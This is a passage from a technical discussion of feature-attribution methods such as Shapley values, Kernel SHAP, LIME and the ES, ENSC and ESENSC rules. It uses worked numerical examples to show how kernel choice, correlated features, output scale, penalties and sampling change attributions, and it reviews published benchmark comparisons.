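Take f = x1 + x2 + x3, where all features are standard normal, the first two have a correlation of 0.5 and the third is independent of both. The case to explain is (1, 1, 1). When only x1 = 1 is known, the expected value of x2 rises from 0 to 0.5, so feature 1 alone raises the expected prediction by 1.5.

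| Known features S | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none (∅) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| all three (N) | 3 | 3 |

Features 1 and 2 each raise the prediction by 1.5 alone but only by 2 together, so their interaction term is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. The Shapley value splits this term between the two features and gives (1, 1, 1). Equal surplus (ES) spreads it over all three features and gives (1.17, 1.17, 0.67), while its leave-one-out counterpart ENSC gives (0.83, 0.83, 1.33). Feature 3 adds exactly 1 to every coalition, but only the Shapley value gives it 1.

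The Shapley values here are the same as under interventional averaging, although Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions give different Shapley values whenever features depend on each other. That is too strong for a single prediction. With coefficients β1 and β2 and correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley value of feature 1 is

φ_1 = β1x1 + ρ(β2x1 − β1x2)/2

and the second term happens to be zero in this case. For the case (2, 0, 1) it is not, and the conditional Shapley values are (2.5, −0.5, 1) instead of (2, 0, 1).

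Correlation among more features creates terms that involve more features. If three standard normal features all have pairwise correlations of 0.5 and each equals 1, a model that adds them up has three pairwise terms of −1.33 and a three-way term of 1. Adding a fourth, independent feature, also equal to 1, makes the Shapley and uniform kernels disagree. The Shapley kernel gives the fourth feature an attribution of 1, and the uniform kernel gives it 1.0625.

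The effect can be large in the additive rent model, where a central location adds a fixed 300 dollars. Suppose again that all central flats measure 40 square metres and all others 80, and that balconies are independent of both. The model predicts 990 dollars for a central flat with a balcony, 10 below the average. Interventional averaging gives −200 dollars to area, 150 to location and 40 to the balcony under every kernel. Under conditional averaging, area reveals location and vice versa, so either one alone lowers the prediction by 50 dollars and the second adds nothing. The shares now depend on the kernel:

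| Rule | Area ($) | Location ($) | Balcony ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | −25.00 | −25.00 | 40.00 |
| ES | −33.33 | −33.33 | 56.67 |
| ENSC | −16.67 | −16.67 | 23.33 |

One-way dependence between features has a similar effect. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model αX1 + βX2 in which X1 determines X2 through a known rule, but X2 does not reveal X1. Compared with interventional averaging, the Shapley value moves half of feature 2's contribution, β(x2 − E[X2])/2, to feature 1. Every efficient symmetric kernel does the same when there are only two features, but with a third, the kernels would disagree about the interaction term behind this shift.

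Dependence between features can also cancel an interaction in the model. Adding 2x1x2 to the model in the first example creates a conditional interaction term of +1 for the case (1, 1, 1), which cancels the −1 from the correlation. The game is then additive although the model is not, so every kernel gives (1.5, 1.5, 1). *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example of a similar cancellation for a different game, in which v(S) is the share of the outcome's variance that the features in S explain. Two correlated features that interact each explain half of the variance alone and all of it together, as two independent features without an interaction can.

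### Conditional or interventional averages?

The main objection to interventional averaging is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these inputs for two correlated features, and some lie far outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that this can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) argues for conditional averaging for this reason.

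The main objection to conditional averaging is that it gives shares to features the model doesn't use. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) discusses the model f = X1 + X3 with on-off features, where X2 always equals X3. Suppose each feature is on half the time, X1 is independent of the other two, and all three are on. The conditional Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so X2 gets a share even though the model ignores it. (X2 and X3 each get half as much as X1, although *Shapley Sets* says they would each get more.) Removing X2 from the list of features doubles the share of X3, although no prediction changes. The kernels also disagree here, since ES gives each feature 1/3 and ENSC gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

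Conditional averages are also harder to compute, because they require estimating the distribution of the missing features for every combination of known ones. This may be part of why software has moved towards interventional averages. Mayer and Wüthrich still describe TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, as based on a conditional value function, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional one by default. Old and new releases may therefore give different shares for the same model and kernel.

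Much of the dispute is about what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares interventional and conditional Shapley values on linear models with correlated features. Interventional values were better for deciding how to change a model's prediction, as a rejected loan applicant would want to do. In an experiment with gene-expression data, the aim was to discover which features truly mattered. Conditional values found more of them when the model was sparse, meaning it was fitted with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Interventional values also improved when the model itself spread its coefficients over correlated features, so one can account for correlation when fitting the model instead of when explaining it.

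People may find the less realistic averages easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several Shapley variants, and the one they found clearest draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution, ignoring even the correlations among the missing features. For an additive model, the game is the same as when whole rows are drawn, because a_j depends only on the distribution of feature j.

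The objection about extrapolation is also weaker for additive models. A central flat of 80 square metres may not exist, but the model evaluates the term for area at 80 and the term for location at "central", and both values occur in the data. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, note that interventional averages over all features but one always recover the terms of an additive function, while conditional averages do so only if the features are independent. This is a good reason to use interventional averages to find out what an additive model computes. Finding out what a flat's location indicates about its rent requires conditional averages, and one then has to choose a kernel.

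A third option is to give interacting features a joint share instead of dividing the interaction between them. Sivill and Flach search for groups of features such that no group interacts with another, and give each group a single share, v(group) − v(∅). They apply this to either value function, so a group can reflect an interaction in the model or a dependence in the data. In the first example, features 1 and 2 together get 2 and feature 3 gets 1. The value function is additive across groups, so the kernels agree again, but the two correlated features no longer get separate shares.

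### A model can be additive on only one scale

A logistic regression adds up its features' effects in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then converts the sum into a probability p. The conversion curve is S-shaped and steepest at 50%, so a feature's effect on the probability depends on the other features.

Suppose the log-odds are −3 + 2z1 + 2z2 + z3, and each z goes from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the case being explained. The log-odds rise from −3 to 2, and the probability rises from 4.7% to 88.1%. Feature 3 always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 7 percentage points when it changes first, by 23 after one other feature, and by 15 after both.

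| Rule | Shares in log-odds | Shares in probability |
|---|---|---|
| ES | (2, 2, 1) | (0.328, 0.328, 0.178) |
| Shapley | (2, 2, 1) | (0.341, 0.341, 0.151) |
| ENSC | (2, 2, 1) | (0.355, 0.355, 0.124) |

In log-odds, feature 3 gets half as much attribution as feature 1 under every kernel. In probability, it gets 54% as much under ES and 35% under ENSC. Correlation doesn't contribute to this disagreement, and interventional averaging doesn't prevent it.

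The agreement in log-odds also depends on the order of the calculation. With many baseline rows, one has to convert each prediction to log-odds before averaging. Averaging the probabilities first generally gives a game that is not additive on either the probability or the log-odds scale, because the log-odds transformation is nonlinear.

Kernels can also disagree on models that multiply their terms, which are additive on the log scale. For example, suppose an insurance premium of 400 dollars doubles for young drivers, rises by half in cities and rises by a fifth for old cars. If the baseline has none of these features and the case has all three, the premium rises from 400 to 1,440 dollars. On the log scale, every kernel recovers the factors 2, 1.5 and 1.2. In dollars, ES gives (520, 320, 200) and ENSC gives (586.67, 346.67, 106.67), so the old car's share is nearly twice as large under ES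 as under ENSC.

Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), in *X-SHAP*, turn this into a method for models with positive predictions. They run Kernel SHAP on the logarithm of the prediction and convert the shares back into factors, so the baseline times all the factors gives the prediction. Averaging logarithms amounts to replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric mean. For a model whose logarithm is linear, feature j gets the factor

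ψ_j = exp(β_j(x_j − E[X_j]))

which is the exponential of its share in a linear regression. Bouneder and colleagues assume independent features for this formula, but that is unnecessary with interventional averages, because the logarithm is additive before any averaging takes place.

Independence matters if one averages the predictions before taking the logarithm. The game is then additive when the features are independent, but the factors differ from those obtained by averaging the logarithms. If half the drivers are young and being young doubles the prediction, a young driver's factor is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 with the arithmetic mean and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 with the geometric mean.

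### LIME's bandwidth and bins

LIME's software for tabular data departs from the regression over coalitions. By default, it divides the range of each feature into four bins with equal numbers of data points. For each artificial case, it picks a bin for every feature independently and draws a value within that bin. A feature counts as present if this value falls into the same bin as the feature's value in the case being explained. Each artificial case has weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features in a different bin and ν is the bandwidth, the counterpart of the width σ in LIME's original kernel.

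The zero-error argument doesn't apply here, because the model's output varies within a bin while the on-off variables stay the same. Even so, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that with many samples and no penalty, the coefficient of feature j in an additive model depends only on that feature's function f_j. For a linear model, the paper finds that the size of the coefficients "does not depend on the bandwidth at all".

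The same is true of any additive model. The bandwidth enters their general formula through the factor exp(−1/(2ν²)), which cancels and leaves

coefficient of j = (mean of f_j in the case's own bin) − (mean of f_j in the other bins)

The weights change how much the explained point's own bin counts relative to the others. But all the other bins have the same weight, so neither mean changes. For models that are not additive, the bandwidth matters. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as they varied the bandwidth.

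This result depends on how LIME measures distance. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, based the weights on the actual distance between an artificial case and the original. Values in nearby bins then count more than values in distant ones, which changes the second mean. The bandwidth then also affects the coefficients, even for a linear model, and a poor choice can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

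The number of bins can also cause disagreement under the default weights. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1, is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and equals 1 in the case being explained. Its interventional share is 1. With four bins, the case's bin has a mean of 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so LIME returns the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the case falls into the middle bin, which has a mean of 0, and the others also average 0, so LIME returns 0. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that going from four bins to five moved all of LIME's coefficients for a linear model close to zero.

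### Penalties

LIME can also add a penalty to the errors, either to stabilise the shares or to shorten the explanation. The penalty pulls the shares away from the true contributions a_j, even in an additive game.

Consider a regression over all coalitions with a free intercept and the penalty λ · (φ_1² + ... + φ_n²). Under LIME's kernel the on-off variables are uncorrelated, so each share has a simple solution:

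φ_j = a_j · K/(K + λ), with K = W · p(1 − p)

Here W is the total weight of all coalitions, and p is the inclusion probability from the weighted Banzhaf value. W, p and the shrinkage all depend on the kernel.

The next table shows the additive game with contributions (1, 2, 3). The uniform kernel gives each of the eight coalitions a weight of 1. The exponential kernel gives the full coalition a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each missing feature. K is 2 for the uniform kernel and 0.75 for the exponential one.

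| Penalty | Uniform kernel | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Squared shares, λ = 1 | (0.67, 1.33, 2) | (0.43, 0.86, 1.29) |
| Absolute shares, λ = 2 | (0.5, 1.5, 2.5) | (0, 0.67, 1.67) |

The penalty on absolute values, known as the lasso, reduces the size of each share by up to λ/(2K) and sets small shares to zero, so it also selects features. In this example, it removes feature 1 under the exponential kernel but keeps it under the uniform one.

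Most of the difference comes from the total weight, which is 8 for the uniform kernel and 3.375 for the exponential one. This total matters when there is a penalty, because doubling the weights has the same effect as halving λ.

If the regression also imposes efficiency, the squared penalty pulls the shares towards an equal split. For a symmetric kernel, the differences between features are multiplied by κ/(κ + λ), where κ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain feature i but not feature j. The scaling condition sets κ to 1, so all scaled kernels still agree. For λ = 1, they give (1.5, 2, 2.5), whereas Lundberg and Lee's unscaled weights give (1.6, 2, 2.4).

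With LIME's default settings, the penalty has little effect. The software uses λ = 1 with 5,000 samples and a bandwidth of √(0.75n) for n features, and Garreau and von Luxburg found the results indistinguishable from those of a regression without a penalty. With λ = 1,000, they saw clear shrinkage. By the formula above, the default penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 0.2% with ten features. A bandwidth of 0.5 would reduce the total weight so much that the same penalty would shrink them by roughly 97%. The bandwidth doesn't affect an additive model's coefficients when there is no penalty, but a narrow bandwidth combined with a penalty can shrink them almost to zero.

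### Sampling when only part of the game is additive

Sampling alone does not spoil the agreement, since Kernel SHAP is exact for an additive game once the sampled coalitions determine the shares.

Mayer and Wüthrich show, however, that Kernel SHAP lacks a property they call additive recovery. Suppose the features fall into groups that don't interact with each other. An estimate has this property if the shares within each group add up to the correct total. Sampling orders of arrival gives estimates with this property, even from a single order. As the features in a group arrive, their contributions add up to the group's total contribution, and features from other groups that arrive in between don't affect them. A feature that interacts with no other is a group of its own, so it gets its exact share from any order.

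Mayer and Wüthrich compare two sampling methods on a game with nine features in three groups. The groups' exact totals are 0.3981, 3.5639 and −0.7954. Sampling one feature order and its reverse reproduces all three totals, but Kernel SHAP with 100 sampled coalitions and their complements gives −0.9400 for the third group instead of −0.7954.

The two results fit together because the first requires the whole game to be additive. Take the contributions (1, 2, 3) again and add an interaction of 6 between features 1 and 2. With efficiency imposed, two coalitions are enough to determine the shares:

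| Sampled coalitions | Shares without the interaction | Shares with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2} | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 9) |
| {1} and {3} | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 8, 3) |
| {1, 3} and {2, 3} | (1, 2, 3) | (7, 8, −3) |

Without an interaction, every sample of coalitions gives the same shares. When there is one, no additive division fits all the coalitions, so the errors depend on which coalitions are sampled and can change feature 3's share. Adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives shares of (1, 8, 3), and the reverse order gives (7, 2, 3), so feature 3 gets 3 in both orders. The average of the two is the Shapley value, (4, 5, 3).

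Mayer and Wüthrich prefer sampling orders for this reason, but their own results are mixed. An order and its reverse require about 2n evaluations of the game, while a coalition and its complement require two. In their example with ten features, sampling orders gave smaller errors for the same number of samples, but Kernel SHAP was more accurate for the same number of evaluations.

### A test on forty datasets

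Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on models whose terms they could read off directly in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023). They trained linear regressions on 20 tabular datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 others. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so, like logistic regression, it is additive in log-odds. Both methods used 5,000 samples and explained the classifiers in log-odds, so the choice of scale can't account for any disagreement.

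For linear and logistic regression, the benchmark for feature j was its coefficient times its value, w_jx_j. Rahnama and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute size of their shares and compared this ranking with the benchmark's using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match. They also tested local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the prediction.

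| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

The paper concludes that LIME and SHAP pass the test for linear regression but fail it for the two classifiers, and that neither can be trusted for high-stakes classification.

The benchmark is questionable, though, because it uses the products w_jx_j, which leave out the mean. The exact share in a linear model is w_j(x_j − E[X_j]). In the worked example, the exact shares are 4, −3 and 2, while the products are 10, −4 and 5. By absolute value, the benchmark ranks feature 3 above feature 2 and the exact shares rank it below, so a method that returned the exact shares would score 0.5.

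Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features, which makes their means roughly zero and removes most of this problem. They coded categorical features as columns of zeros and ones, whose means are not zero. For logistic regression, the six datasets without categorical features have an average score of 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. For the other 14, both averages are 0.01. The missing mean probably explains part of this gap, but correlations this close to zero suggest that something else went wrong too.

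The LPI results support the same conclusion. In an additive model, replacing feature j's value changes the output by exactly −a_j on average, so LPI and SHAP should produce the same absolute values if they use the same rows. Yet on an earthquake dataset, SHAP scored 0.845 for linear regression and LPI scored −0.105. The definitions can't explain that difference, which leaves the choice of rows or the implementation.

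SHAP's scores for linear regression stayed constant as the number of samples varied. This surprised Rahnama and colleagues, but it follows from the zero-error argument. The scores for logistic regression changed with the preprocessing, although the models' accuracy hardly did. Rescaling the features to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardising them lowered LIME's average from 0.258 to 0.165 and raised SHAP's from 0.212 to 0.239. Preprocessing can affect the scores because shifting a feature by a constant changes w_jx_j but not the feature's distance from its mean, so the benchmark changes even when the exact shares stay the same.

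## How far do the kernels differ on trained models?

How much two kernels differ on a trained model depends on the interactions the model has learned. Complement-symmetric kernels differ from the Shapley kernel only when three or more features interact. Equal surplus (ES), its leave-one-out counterpart ENSC and the kernels based on locality usually differ from it even when features interact only in pairs. Experiments fit this pattern. ESENSC, a modified half-and-half mixture of ES and ENSC, stays close to the exact Shapley values, although ES and ENSC separately do not.

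### The ESENSC rule

In the ESENSC rule of Hiraki and colleagues (2026), each feature starts with the average of its solo gain and its drop:

b_j = ½ · [v(j) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N without j)]

The remainder is

R = v(N) − v(∅) − (b_1 + ... + b_n)

ESENSC divides R equally among the active features, those whose gain or drop is not zero. This division has the smallest squared distance from the averages b_j of all divisions that satisfy efficiency and assign zero to inactive features.

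Restricting the remainder to active features keeps null features from receiving any of it, but also excludes features that matter only in coalitions of intermediate size. With four or more features, any rule that evaluates only the smallest and largest coalitions and gives null features zero must give these features zero too. This is because one could make such a feature null by changing only the intermediate values, which would not affect the rule's output.

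ESENSC needs 18 values of the game for 8 features and 34 for 16, compared with 256 and 65,536 for the exact Shapley values.

### Distance from the exact Shapley values

Hiraki and colleagues trained a neural network and an XGBoost model, which is an ensemble of decision trees, on the California Housing data from the 1990 US census. They added noise features to the eight in the data to bring the total to 16, about the largest number for which they could still compute exact Shapley values.

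The distance from the Shapley values is the sum of the absolute differences over all features and cases, divided by the sum of |v(N) − v(∅)| over all cases. For the flat in the original rent model, ES differs from the Shapley values by 8.33, 8.33 and 16.67 dollars, so its distance is 33.33/490, or 6.8%. ENSC has the same distance because its errors are the same size with opposite signs, and ESENSC has a distance of zero.

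An earlier version of the experiment averaged the differences over features and divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. By that measure, most methods seemed to improve as the number of features grew, probably because the noise features had small attributions and lowered the average. The newer measure avoids this problem by adding up the differences.

ES and ENSC were relatively far from the Shapley values on the neural network, but their mixture, ESENSC, was about as close as Permutation SHAP, a standard approximation that samples orders of arrival. ESENSC was also close on XGBoost. The rule adapted from the Gately value, which mixes solo gains and drops with a weight that depends on the game, was very close on the neural network and slightly less close on XGBoost.

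Hiraki and colleagues also ranked the features within each case and correlated these rankings with the Shapley ranking. ESENSC again agreed closely with the Shapley values, more closely than many of the approximations did. Its rank correlation was very close to 1 on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit lines.

The kernel explains little of the distance for some of the other methods. Kernel SHAP was an outlier on the neural network, although it uses the Shapley kernel. Eight features give only 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and a regression on all of them would return the exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP's error must therefore come from sampling too few coalitions or from another setting.

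TreeSHAP also computes Shapley values, yet ESENSC compared favourably with it on XGBoost. TreeSHAP differs from the benchmark because of the averages it uses. Its default version in this experiment uses conditional averages, and the interventional version depends on which rows it receives as background data. Changing the averages can therefore change the attributions more than changing the kernel.

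The proportional rules did worst among the alternatives that need little computation. They divide the total in proportion to solo gains or drops, which can give very wrong shares when these have different signs. In an example from the paper, two features have solo gains of 10 and −9 and together add 15. The solo gains sum to 1, so dividing in proportion to them multiplies each by 15 and gives 150 and −135. Every efficient symmetric kernel gives 17 and −2. The proportional rule still returns the correct shares in any additive game whose total is not zero, so a test on linear regressions would not reveal the problem.

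### What the small gap implies about interactions

If these models were additive, ES and ENSC would have matched the Shapley values exactly. Their errors on the neural network show that it had learned interactions, and the much smaller error of the mixture gives some indication of how large those interactions are.

Suppose a game contains a single interaction among t of its n features, with t less than n. If ES gives a feature e more than its Shapley value, ENSC gives it (t − 1) · e less than its Shapley value. The half-and-half mixture of the two therefore differs from the Shapley value by −(t − 2)/2 · e.

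| Features in the interaction | Error of ENSC relative to ES | Error of the mixture relative to ES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | −4 | −1.5 |

For pairwise interactions, the errors of ES and ENSC cancel exactly in the mixture. For a four-way interaction, the mixture is no closer to the Shapley values than ES is, and for larger ones it is further away. ESENSC can do better than the mixture if it excludes a feature. On the neural network, the mixture was much closer than ES, so interactions of four or more features probably contributed little to the attributions or largely cancelled. Three-way interactions may have had some effect, but they can't have dominated if the mixture's error was well under half that of ES.

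The results for the other two close methods support this reading. Permutation SHAP uses each order of arrival together with its reverse, which gives exact Shapley values when the only interactions are pairwise. The Gately rule also gives the Shapley values in that case, unless the pairwise terms sum to zero. If their sum is P, the solo gains add up to P less than the total and the drops add up to P more, so the rule gives each a weight of 1/2.

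ESENSC is not necessarily a safe substitute on every model. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that it may underrepresent interactions in intermediate coalitions, and leave open exactly when the two rules differ.

### Kernels compared on retrained models

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, developed a sampling method for Shapley values and compared it with several of the kernels. They retrain the model on every subset S of the features rather than averaging one model's predictions. In their game, v(S) is the retrained model's accuracy, measured by R² (the explained share of the variance) for regression and by the F1 score for classification. The attributions therefore measure how important each feature is to the model as a whole, rather than how much it contributes to a single prediction.

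Kernels that agree on additive models can disagree when the game scores each subset of features by R². If a linear regression has two identical features, either one alone gives the same R² as both together, so the features interact in the game even though the regression has no interaction term.

Their smallest dataset contains 437 samples of concrete with 15 features. The models predict the concrete's compressive strength and are either LightGBM, another ensemble of trees, or TabM, a neural network for tabular data. To score a ranking, Liu and colleagues remove the features from the top down, retrain the model after each removal and record the loss in accuracy. They weight the successive losses by 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so a ranking scores higher if it puts important features first. The next table gives these scores and the rank correlations with the exact Shapley values. The correlations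 were calculated from the published rankings.

| Rule | LightGBM: rank correlation | LightGBM: removal score | TabM: rank correlation | TabM: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 0.532 | 1 | 0.491 |
| Uniform | 0.98 | 0.529 | 0.95 | 0.493 |
| Linear | 0.97 | 0.528 | 0.95 | 0.490 |
| Exponential | 0.66 | 0.459 | 0.92 | 0.496 |
| ES | 0.96 | 0.352 | 0.89 | 0.384 |
| FESP | 0.96 | 0.424 | 0.89 | 0.384 |

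The uniform kernel, which is complement-symmetric, comes closest to the Shapley values on LightGBM and ties with the linear kernel on TabM. The linear kernel does almost as well overall, which isn't surprising because it gives the members of a pairwise interaction only slightly more credit than the Shapley kernel does, and the difference shrinks as the number of features grows.

The exponential kernel stands out on LightGBM. It ranks the amount of mine tailings second and the fine aggregate eleventh, whereas the Shapley values rank them ninth and fifth. This may be because the exponential kernel compares features mainly in large coalitions. Every symmetric kernel with efficiency compares two features by adding each in turn to the same coalitions. With 15 features, the resulting coalitions average 7.5 members under the Shapley and uniform kernels, 7.9 under the linear kernel and 9.7 under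 the exponential kernel. Adding a tenth feature to a model that already has nine may raise R² only slightly, so the exponential ranking can depend on small differences in R².

ES has a high rank correlation on LightGBM but the lowest removal score. It gives every feature the same share of the surplus, so it ranks features by their solo accuracy. This puts water content and superplasticizer first and second, ahead of the concrete's age, which ranks first by Shapley value. The removal score penalises mistakes at the top of the list most heavily, while rank correlation treats a swap at the top like a swap at the bottom. The two measures can therefore rank the rules differently.

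FESP gives exactly the same ranking as ES on TabM, and its formula explains why. With v(∅) = 0, Liu and colleagues define it as

φ_j = w · v(j) − (1 − w) · v(N without j)

w = [v(N) + M] / [G + M]

where G is the sum of the solo values v(j) and M is the sum of the values v(N without j). The section on kernels rejected this formula because its shares don't add up with w = 1/2. With Liu and colleagues' weight they do add up, so that objection applies only to other weights. For the flat, measured from the baseline, w is about 1.04 and the shares are 266.06, 166.06 and 57.88 dollars, almost the same as under ES. M usually dominates both the numerator and the denominator when there are many features, so w stays close to 1 and FESP close to ES. The corrected version from the section on kernels has a weight of 1/2 for the flat and returns the Shapley values, so results for one version of FESP say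 little about the other.

The Adult census task is to predict from 11 features whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The three kernels that use all coalition sizes again resembled the Shapley kernel, with removal scores within 4% of its score for both models. But with TabM, all three ranked occupation first, while the Shapley values ranked education first and occupation third.

Small differences in the removal score deserve little weight. On Adult with LightGBM, the new sampling method scored 0.0732, and the exact Shapley values it approximates scored 0.0700. An approximation can't be more accurate than its target, so the score measures something other than closeness to the Shapley values.

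The uniform, linear and exponential kernels also save no computation. Like exact Shapley values, they need a retrained model for every subset. On the concrete data with TabM, each took more than three hours, while ES took about six seconds. The third dataset, on crime in US communities, has 121 features, too many to compute exact Shapley values or any of these three kernels. ES scored 0.171 with LightGBM and 0.232 with TabM, against 0.201 and 0.241 for the new sampling method. These scores don't measure how far ES is from the exact Shapley values, which are unavailable here.

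### Earlier comparisons

Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino, who proposed the linear and exponential kernels, tested how much such kernels change the attributions. In a Japanese conference paper, *カーネル関数に基づくSHAPとその代替的な手法の比較分析* ("A comparative analysis of SHAP and alternative methods based on kernel functions", 2025), they found clear differences between the methods in a numerical example and in gold price data. These differences are compatible with the small gaps for ESENSC, because kernels that favour large coalitions can differ from the Shapley kernel even when all interactions are pairwise.

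*Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022) also tested equal weights, by comparing the Banzhaf value with the Shapley value on tree ensembles. The two gave essentially the same average importance, as one would expect if pairwise interactions dominate. But averages can agree even if the attributions for individual predictions differ.

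Karczmarz and colleagues also found the Banzhaf value faster to compute and more robust to numerical errors. For an ensemble of T trees with at most L leaves each, their algorithm takes time proportional to TL + n, while the Shapley algorithm they compare it with takes time proportional to TLD² + n, where D is the maximum depth.

In *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-based Attribution Methods*, Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard reported better attribution maps for ES and FESP. These results may be a reason to choose one of the two rules, but they don't measure how far its shares are from the Shapley values.

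Lundberg and Lee's 2016 comparison was the first to draw attention to the kernel, but it is also the hardest to interpret. For each of their two decision trees, they plotted the estimates for three features as the number of model evaluations grew. They repeated every estimate 200 times, so random variation between samples is unlikely to explain the sign changes on the ten-feature tree.

However, LIME's software may not have used anything like a local kernel. Its default settings divide each numerical feature into four bins, so a feature of an artificial case falls into the same bin as the original only a quarter of the time. With ten features, each mismatch reduces the case's weight by just 6%. After this weighting, each feature is effectively present with a probability of 0.26, and the average case differs from the original in more than seven features.

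If the 2016 comparison used these defaults, even pairwise interactions could have reversed the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose a feature has a solo gain of 1 and an interaction of −0.8 with each of three others. Its Shapley value includes half of each interaction, which gives −0.2. With an inclusion probability of 0.26, its share includes about a quarter of each, which gives roughly +0.37.

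### Measuring the interactions directly

Hiraki and colleagues (2026), Liu and colleagues, and Lundberg and Lee (2016) didn't measure the interaction terms in their trained models. The abstracts of the gold-price paper and the papers by Condevaux and colleagues and Karczmarz and colleagues report no such measurement. The ESENSC paper doesn't apply its formula for the gap from the Shapley value to the California or HELOC models.

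Anyone who computes exact Shapley values from all 2^n coalitions already has the data needed to calculate every interaction. With eight features, the 256 values of the game determine 28 pairwise terms, 56 three-way terms and 163 terms involving four or more features, all by subtraction and without running the model again. Adding up the absolute values of the higher-order terms would show whether they are small or merely cancel each other out.

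When a model has too many features for a full check of additivity, the values that ESENSC uses allow a partial one. The sum of the drops minus the sum of the solo gains equals the sum of t · d_T over all interactions, where t is the number of features in T. If this difference isn't zero, the game is not additive. For the flat, it is 540 − 440 = 100 dollars, twice the 50-dollar interaction between area and location.

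The remainder R is the sum of (1 − t/2) · d_T over all interactions of three or more features, so a nonzero R proves that at least three features interact. An R of zero doesn't rule out such interactions, because a three-way interaction of 2 and a four-way interaction of −1, for example, would cancel.

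## What reasons are there to prefer one kernel when they disagree?

When kernels disagree, the main reason to prefer the Shapley kernel is that it never gives a share to null features. Other kernels approximate the model more closely near the case being explained, rank features better for prediction, or need fewer runs of the model. Reporting the interactions themselves also avoids much of the choice.

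### Credit for features the model ignores

Suppose the data for the original rent model also record the colour of the front door, which the model doesn't use. The door colour is a null feature. There are now four features, and area and location still have an interaction of 50 dollars. By the division formula, each feature outside a pairwise interaction gets (1 − 2β_2)/4 of it, which gives the door colour these shares:

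| Kernel | Share of door colour ($) |
|---|---|
| Single features (ES) | 12.50 |
| Shapley, uniform | 0 |
| Concave | −2.17 |
| Linear | −3.13 |
| Exponential | −4.17 |
| One feature missing (ENSC) | −12.50 |

An auditor who used equal surplus (ES) would conclude that the door raised the predicted rent by 12.50 dollars. The auditor would reach the same kind of conclusion about a more sensitive column, such as the applicant's nationality, even if the model ignored it.

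The uniform kernel gives zero here only because the interaction involves two features. In a game that consists of a single interaction, every feature outside that interaction is null. The Shapley kernel is the only efficient symmetric kernel that gives these features zero for interactions of every size. It also gives null features zero in every other game, because a null feature appears in no interaction terms and the Shapley kernel divides each term only among the features in it.

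Lundberg and Lee based their 2017 argument for the kernel on a related property, consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's share must not fall. ES violates this in the two rent models. The balcony adds 40 dollars to every coalition whether the central premium is fixed or grows with the floor area, but switching from the growing premium to the fixed one lowers its ES share from 56.67 to 40 dollars.

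The argument also depends on efficiency and symmetry. Without efficiency, other kernels pass the null-feature test, including the one that produces the Banzhaf value, as Covert and colleagues note. Other efficient rules also pass if symmetry isn't required. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the Weber set, in which features arrive in a random order but some orders can be more likely than others. If location always arrives before area, for instance, location gets 150 dollars, area 300 and the balcony 40. Someone who believes that location influences floor area, and not the reverse, might prefer this division to the Shapley values of 175, 275 and 40.

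One can also repair a rule by hand. ESENSC, the modified mixture of ES and ENSC, excludes features whose solo gain and drop are both zero, but this makes the attributions jump when such a feature gains even a tiny effect. With four features and a single interaction of 12 among the first three, ESENSC gives (4, 4, 4, 0), like the Shapley value. If feature 4 now adds 0.01 to every coalition it joins, ESENSC includes it in the correction and returns (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, −1.49), while the Shapley value changes only to (4, 4, 4, 0.01).

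### Are the axioms convincing for non-additive models?

Kumar and colleagues doubt that axioms from game theory justify a measure of feature importance. They mainly question the additivity axiom for sums of games, which a game theory textbook they cite calls "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

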